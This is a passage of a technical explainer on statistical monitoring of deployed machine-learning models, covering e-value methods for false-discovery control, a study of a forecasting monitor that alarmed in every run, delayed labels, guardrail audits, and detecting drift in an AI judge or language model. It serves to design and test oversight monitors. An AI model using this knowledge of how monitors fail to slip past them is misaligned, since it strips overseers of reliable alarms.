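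The two taxi studies also got different results from e-LOND itself. Zhang and colleagues' version made about 31 reports within the unusual periods, while Xu and colleagues' made 8. The choice of weights and other settings can evidently matter more than the refinements.

Even with these refinements, a long period without reports makes later problems harder to report. With α = 5%, donated evidence can lower the threshold by at most 5% if there are no earlier reports, and by at most half after nine reports. SCORE's refunds for strong evidence also depend on earlier reports.

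If a decision can wait, online e-BH, from Fischer and colleagues, lets the operator go back and report earlier checks. Suppose the tenth check has an e-value of 300. Under e-LOND, it never leads to a report because it is below the threshold of 2,200. Online e-BH reports it once there are eight reports in total, including this one, because the threshold is then 2,200/8 = 275. The method works under any dependence between checks and never makes fewer reports than e-LOND.

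### Inventing checks from data

Fischer and Ramdas (2025), in *Admissible online closed testing must employ e-values*, point out that nobody has to list the hypotheses in advance, since each can be based on the data from earlier tests. But the data that suggested a check can't also serve as fresh evidence in that check.

Suppose the delivery company has 100 districts, and its model is sound in all of them. For each district, a bet pays 100 with a probability of 1% and nothing otherwise, independently of the others. An engineer who picks the best district after seeing March's results has a 63% chance of finding a payoff of 100. The chosen bet therefore has an expected payoff of 63, so its payoff is not an e-value. If the engineer instead uses March's results to pick a district and bets on April's, the chance of a payoff of 100 is 1%, whatever happened in March.

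When waiting for new data would take too long, the engineer can divide the largest of the 100 payoffs by 100. The result is never larger than their average, which is a valid e-value. This correction requires a list of all the candidates, fixed before anyone looks at the data. An agent that reads the data before suggesting a check provides no such list. In that case the operator can record the check and its bet, then use only outcomes that arrive later.

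Checks that raise no alarm also have to stay in the sequence. If an engineer ran 100 checks and entered only the most striking one, as check number 1, that check would need an e-value of only 40 to raise an alarm, and the FDR guarantee would no longer hold.

### When the false discovery rate is the wrong target

A system that creates its own checks can report one fault many times, and each report counts separately toward the FDR. If a model fails in the rain, separate checks could report this for each of 50 districts. All 50 reports would be correct, but the next check, even an unrelated one, would then need only 1/51 of the evidence it would need without them. Combining the 50 into one report prevents this.

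An FDR limit is also an average over possible runs. A limit of 5% allows every report to be false in one run out of twenty. When a large share of false reports would have severe consequences, Fischer and Ramdas therefore recommend bounds that hold with high probability. Their method, SeqE-Guard, multiplies the e-values of successive checks, each of which must be fair given the earlier ones. Whenever the product reaches 1/α, the method adds one to a lower bound on the number of real faults and removes the largest e-value from the product.

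In their example, α is 5% and the e-values are 5, 4, 0.8, 0.5 and 14. The first two multiply to 20, so at least one of those two checks has found a real fault. The method then removes the 5, and the other four multiply to 22.4, which raises the bound to at least two real faults among the five checks. With 95% probability, all the bounds are correct at all times, but they don't identify the faulty parts. e-LOND would report nothing in this example because no single e-value is large enough.

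Under e-LOND, the time it takes to report a dangerous fault depends on how many unrelated checks came first and how many of them led to reports. As with e-BH, checks that can shut a system down should therefore have their own false-alarm allowance. If ten permanent checks split a 1% lifetime limit equally, each needs a wealth of 1,000 to raise an alarm, however many other checks the model adds.

Checks for newly discovered hazards can form a separate sequence with another 1% limit and thresholds that don't depend on earlier reports. With the weights 1/(t(t + 1)), the first check must reach a wealth of 200 and the fifth must reach 3,000.

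## When the assumptions fail, and what to do after an alarm

Every guarantee so far assumes something about the scores, for example that a sound model's scores are exchangeable. If a sound model's scores violate that assumption for harmless reasons, the monitor will keep raising alarms however carefully the operator sets the threshold. In *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, Han and Qu (2026) measured how often this happened in one forecasting system.

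### A monitor that raised an alarm in every run

In this system, a pretrained model forecasts the next 96 values of a series, such as weather readings or road traffic. A Kalman filter uses recent errors to rescale and shift the forecasts. A conformal test martingale bets on the size of the filter's errors and raises an alarm when its wealth reaches 20, the threshold for limiting the lifetime chance of a false alarm to 5%. Each alarm makes the filter adapt faster.

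Han and Qu ran three versions of the monitor on five public series, with three forecasting models and three random seeds, for 135 runs. They also ran two control experiments on synthetic data.

| Data | Runs with an alarm | Most expected under the 5% limit |
|---|---|---|
| Exchangeable synthetic scores, fed straight to the monitor | At most 1 of 60 | 3 |
| Real series with no corrupted labels | 135 of 135 | 7 |
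| Synthetic series without drift, run through the whole system | 60 of 60 | 3 |

The first row suggests that the monitor's code worked. The last row shows that the system can cause alarms by itself, since nothing in those series drifted. Switching to another detector didn't help. When Han and Qu replayed the real runs through Shiryaev–Roberts and CUSUM e-detectors, both raised alarms in all 135. With a threshold of 10,000, Shiryaev–Roberts raised a median of 320 alarms per run, compared with about five at most if the scores were exchangeable.

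### Where the alarms came from

One cause is that the forecasts overlap. The filter issues a new 96-step forecast at every step, so successive scores share 95 of their 96 outcomes, and one extreme outcome raises 96 scores in a row. Suppose each of these scores has a conformal p-value of 0.95, and the gambler uses the earlier payoff 1 + η(p − 0.5) with η = 1. The gambler's wealth grows by a factor of 1.45 with each score and passes 20 after nine. Nine p-values this high in a row would be very unlikely if the scores were exchangeable, but here a single extreme outcome produces them all.

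A follow-up study, *The Premise Is the Problem* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026), isolated this effect by simulating independent errors and changing only whether successive forecasts shared them. A textbook martingale reached the threshold in 2 or 3 of 60 runs when each forecast had fresh errors, and in 58 or 59 when forecasts shared errors. When errors are shared, scores k steps apart have a correlation of (96 − k)/96, which reaches zero only at k = 96.

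Keeping every 96th score restored the guarantee in this simulation, provided the filter's parameters were correct and fixed. This is the earlier remedy for forecasts several steps ahead. With hourly data, it leaves only one score every four days, so collecting 1,000 takes about 11 years.

Real errors also persist from one hour to the next, which is a second source of dependence. When Han and colleagues removed the filter and scored the pretrained models' own errors, all 45 runs still reached the threshold.

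The alarms on drift-free synthetic series had a different cause. The filter was still estimating the size of the noise when monitoring began. As the estimate settled, the average score rose from about 90 to 96, so each new score ranked above most of the previous 250. Variants that held the estimate fixed raised alarms in only 1 to 3 of 60 runs, and a warm-up of 2,000 steps instead of 500 eliminated the alarms. But on the real series, holding the estimate fixed made no difference.

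### How the response made a forecast worse

Each alarm changed the filter whose errors the monitor was scoring. After an alarm, the system quadrupled the filter's uncertainty about its parameters, greatly raised the assumed rate of parameter change for the next 50 steps, and altered how quickly the filter discounted old data. Greater uncertainty makes the filter adjust its parameters more in response to the next error, which helps after a lasting change but does harm if that error is a fluke.

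On the weather series, a short period of large errors set off an alarm every five to ten steps, so the response never wore off. A much larger error followed. With one forecasting model, the squared error at that step was 12 times what the same filter produced without a monitor. With the other two models, the errors grew so large that a safety limit ended all six runs. Han and Qu found that the fourfold increase in uncertainty alone reproduced all six failures.

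In these runs, all 96 outcomes were available as soon as each forecast was issued, which is impossible in practice. When the outcomes arrived 96 steps late, no run on the uncorrupted weather series failed in this way, but the monitored filter's final error was still 1.4 to 2.4 times that of the unmonitored one. The response is meant to help the filter recover from real changes, but on synthetic series with such changes, the monitored filter took longer to recover than the unmonitored one in all three runs.

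### What this says about e-values

The study doesn't contradict Ville's inequality, which limits alarms only when the hypothesis under test is true. Han and Qu call the real series clean because nobody had corrupted the labels, but they didn't show that the series were stationary, meaning that their statistical behaviour stayed the same over time. Weather and traffic change with the seasons, so many of the 135 runs may have detected real changes. Even the alarms caused by overlap were correct rejections of exchangeability. They were false only as signs that the filter needed to adapt faster, which is what the operator wanted to know.

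The result of 135 out of 135 is not a false-alarm rate. It is also much weaker evidence than 135 independent tests would provide, because all the runs used the same five series. The synthetic experiments are more informative because the researchers knew that nothing had drifted. They show that a valid e-process for the wrong hypothesis can be useless as an alarm.

A model that predicts a full distribution one step ahead avoids part of the problem, because its PITs are independent if the model is correct. If its errors persist from one step to the next, the model has failed to capture a predictable pattern, and an alarm is justified.

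### Outcomes that arrive late or never

A monitor also needs the true outcomes, which can arrive late. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) puts the delay at several days for card fraud, months to years for insurance claims, and years for some clinical predictions. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) simulated a classifier that began to degrade. A detector that received labels immediately raised an alarm soon after the degradation began. The same detector never raised an alarm when labels arrived a month late, a delay of 18 of the simulation's 20 steps.

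Delayed labels slow detection but needn't cause false alarms. Dubey and Huo (2026) prove in *Certified Adaptive Refresh* that a betting monitor keeps its false-alarm guarantee if the model stays fixed, its errors are independent, the delays don't depend on the outcomes, and the monitor sets its stake before each batch of labels arrives.

The condition on delays often fails. Suppose a model correctly gives each of 1,000 payments a 1% chance of fraud, and ten turn out to be fraudulent. Customers report these ten within a week, but the bank counts the other 990 as legitimate only after 60 days without a complaint. A gambler who bets on a 2% fraud rate doubles their wealth with each report and passes the alarm threshold of 100 at the seventh. Their wealth falls to 0.04 once the other labels arrive, but by then the false alarm has already been raised.

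The bank can avoid this by settling every bet after the same 60 days. If fraud comes in waves, nearby outcomes are related, and the delay has the same effect as a long forecast horizon. The monitor also has to score the forecast that the model issued when the payment arrived, because nobody acted on later revisions, even if they are more accurate. *When Does Oversampling Help?* (2026) describes this as the usual practice with late labels.

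A model's decisions can prevent some outcomes from being observed. If a guardrail blocks a request, nobody finds out whether the request would have caused harm. Bets on the allowed requests stay fair because the guardrail decides before the outcome, but they provide no evidence about requests it blocks by mistake.

*A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (Prati and de Faria, 2026) shows how random audits of rejected cases can fill this gap. Suppose the guardrail blocks 1,000 requests a day because it gives each a 20% chance of harm, when the true chance is 5%. If staff test 20 of them a day in a safe environment, the best bet reaches a wealth of 100 after about 49 tests, or two and a half days.

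Prati and de Faria also fill in each missing label with the model's own calibrated probabilities until the real one arrives. This works only if labels arrive quickly compared with the monitor's memory. Otherwise, they point out, the estimate contains only the model's own probabilities, and comparing a model with itself can't reveal that it is wrong.

### When the grader changes

Many companies use one AI model, the judge, to grade the answers of another. If the average grade falls, either the product has become worse or the judge has become stricter, perhaps because its supplier updated it without notice. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) distinguishes between these causes using anchors, a fixed set of answers that people graded before monitoring began.

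At regular intervals, the current judge grades one anchor again, and an e-process tests whether the gap between its grades and the human ones has changed. A worse product can't affect this gap, because the anchors never change. A second e-process monitors the grades of new answers. If the anchor e-process raises an alarm first, or within a set number of items after the other alarm, the change is attributed to the judge. Otherwise, an alarm about new answers is attributed to a worse product.

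The table shows the verdicts in 60 simulated runs for each kind of change. The anchors had up to 50 items within which to respond after an alarm about new answers.

| What changed | 200 anchors, one graded every 5 items | 50 anchors, one graded every 20 items |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No alarm 58, judge 2 | No alarm 60 |
| Product | Product 41, no alarm 17, judge 2 | Product 40, no alarm 20 |
| Judge | Judge 60 | Product 48, judge 12 |
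| Both | Judge 60 | Product 50, judge 10 |

With too few anchors, the monitor usually attributed a change in the judge to the product. The stricter judge gave new answers lower grades, which triggered an alarm about 300 items before the anchors provided enough evidence that the judge had changed.

Li also tested two real changes to the judge. When a newer version of the judge gave slightly higher grades, the larger set of anchors detected the change in all 60 runs on one dataset and 50 of 60 on another. This didn't test whether the method identifies the right cause, because the other e-process responds only to falling grades. Instructing the judge to grade more strictly tested this better. When the anchors had 300 items in which to respond, the method attributed the change to the judge in 110 of 120 runs on the first dataset and all 120 on the second.

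For comparison, Li applied a common industry practice to the same anchor grades, repeating an ordinary test at the 5% level on a rolling window after every new observation, with no correction for the repetition. This practice raised false alarms in 75% of the streams without a change on one dataset and 67% on the other, while the e-process raised them in 3% of such streams on both.

If the judge and the product change together, the method is designed to report only the change in the judge, so a real fault in the product can stay hidden until someone repairs the judge. The human grades can also go out of date as people's standards change.

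### How many alarms are real

Even if every assumption holds, most alarms can be false when faults are rare. Suppose a monitor gives one false alarm every 100 days, and the model develops one real fault a year, which the monitor catches with a single alarm. In a year the operator sees 3.65 false alarms and one real one, so only about 22% of alarms are real.

| Real faults | Share of alarms that are real, one false alarm every 100 days | Share that are real, one every 1,000 days |
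|---|---|---|
| Ten a year | 73% | 96% |
| One a year | 22% | 73% |
| One every ten years | 3% | 22% |

A tenfold increase in the average run length is often worth the added delay, which was about 52 observations in the interval example. The operator can also run a second test on data collected after the alarm. If that test has a 5% chance of a false alarm and detects 90% of real faults, then 83% of the alarms it confirms are real, compared with 22% of all alarms before the second test. This works only if the original false alarms were due to chance. If overlapping forecasts caused them, the second test will probably confirm them.

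### Finding the fault and choosing a response

An engineer first needs to know when the problem began. The start of CUSUM's current bet gives an estimate. In the earlier ten-day example, that was day 7, the day of the first miss. This date is only the best fit to data the engineer has already seen, so it has no guarantee of its own.

Comparing groups of forecasts can then show where the fault lies, but the choice of statistic matters. Suppose a fraud detector catches 80% of frauds and wrongly flags 1% of legitimate payments. If fraud rises from 1% to 4% of payments, the detector's overall error rate rises from 1.2% to 1.8%, although it handles each kind of payment as well as before. Prati and de Faria therefore monitor a separate rate for each kind of payment, here the 80% and the 1%. A change in either rate points to the detector itself and shows which kind of payment it now handles worse.

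The frozen copy recommended earlier for catching slow drift can also reveal a change that the live model has already adapted to. Han and colleagues planted a lasting change in their series and ran the same e-detector on the errors of a frozen model and those of an adapting filter. Within 960 steps, the detector raised an alarm in 28 of 45 runs on the frozen model's errors and in none on the filter's, because the filter had already adjusted to the change. Without the planted change, it raised no alarms on the frozen model's errors.

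The response to an alarm should depend on how much harm it would do if the alarm were false. When 22% of alarms are real, an automatic response is worthwhile only if its benefit during a real fault is more than about 3.7 times the harm it does after a false alarm. Shutting down a hospital's diagnostic system would rarely meet that threshold, but asking an engineer to look at a chart usually would.

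In *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, Richter, He and colleagues (2024) suggest using a lightweight sequential test to trigger a more resource-intensive evaluation, so a false alarm leads to one unnecessary evaluation. Their test compares a language model's outputs with those of an approved version, using scores for a trait such as toxicity. They removed the safety training from several models to varying degrees, and the test detected even the least altered versions almost 80% of the time within 2,000 samples.

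If the response has to be automatic, its designers can limit it. Han and colleagues removed the fourfold increase in uncertainty and stopped new alarms from extending a response already under way. When outcomes arrived immediately, runs with runaway errors fell from 60 to 1 out of 450.

### Restarting the monitor

If the monitor keeps its old wealth after a repair, the repaired model starts in a state of alarm because of evidence against the old model. Resetting the wealth to 1 avoids this, but each reset uses up another false-alarm allowance, as the scheduled restarts discussed earlier do.

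The operator can instead divide a single 1% allowance among all the restarts. With the weights 1/(r(r + 1)), the tenth period has a threshold of 11,000. In the interval example, detecting a fault in that period takes about 106 more observations than with a threshold of 100. Under an average run length guarantee, restarting requires no change to the threshold, because the earlier limit on the number of false alarms already accounts for restarts.

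A replacement model also needs new reference data. Dubey and Huo tested this on a system that returns a set of possible answers to each question and should leave out the true answer at most 10% of the time. After they swapped in a smaller model, the system left out the true answer 8.9% of the time when they set its cutoff with new data, but 15.4% of the time when they kept the cutoff based on the old model's scores. The operator has to choose the new model before collecting the reference data, because a model chosen using that data may have scored best on it by chance.

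Any reference sample can be misleading by chance, so Dubey and Huo divide a single error allowance among all the samples, including those for models that the operator tests and then discards.

In return, the monitor doesn't need to restart after routine updates. The gambler bets that the system misses more answers than its current limit allows, and carries the same wealth from one version to the next. The lifetime chance of a false alarm is at most the betting allowance plus the sampling allowance, regardless of the number of updates. But the limits can be loose. With 100 reference questions and a 10% target, one version's limit was 17.5%, so the monitor would not have caught a miss rate of 15%.

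### Testing the monitor itself

Before relying on a monitor, an operator should run it on data where the right answer is known. Exchangeable synthetic scores test the code, but Han and Qu's monitor passed that test and then failed on everything else. The operator should then simulate outcomes from the model's own forecasts, so that any alarm is false, and run them through the whole system with the same overlaps, label delays, learning and automatic responses as in real use.

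Replaying real data from a period that engineers consider sound can reveal problems that simulation misses. In *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation*, a monitor that compared 22 input features with a fixed threshold at every step raised occasional alerts before any drift began. Real data may contain undetected drift, so the operator should investigate alarms raised during a replay before counting them as false.

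The number of runs also limits how precisely a test can estimate the false-alarm rate. If a monitor raises no alarm in 60 independent runs, its true false-alarm rate could still be almost 5%, at 95% confidence. With one alarm in 60, it could be nearly 8%. To support a 1% limit, a test needs about 300 independent runs without an alarm, each as long as the period the operator cares about. Replays of one series with different random seeds don't count as independent runs.

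Planted faults show whether the monitor can detect anything. They should include sudden changes, changes confined to a small group, changes in the judge or the labels, and slow drift. Each type should be planted after both short and long sound periods. The slow drift has to be slow enough to be hard to detect. With the earlier drift of 0.0001 standard deviations per observation, a monitor with a fixed reference would raise an alarm within a test stream of 10,000 observations, but one whose reference lags by 100 observations would not. Planting harmless changes, such as a new mix of customers, shows whether the tolerance works as intended.

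The operator should also trigger an alarm by hand while the model is sound, let the automatic response run, and measure the damage. On the weather series, doing this during a burst of large errors would have shown before deployment that the fourfold increase in uncertainty was dangerous.
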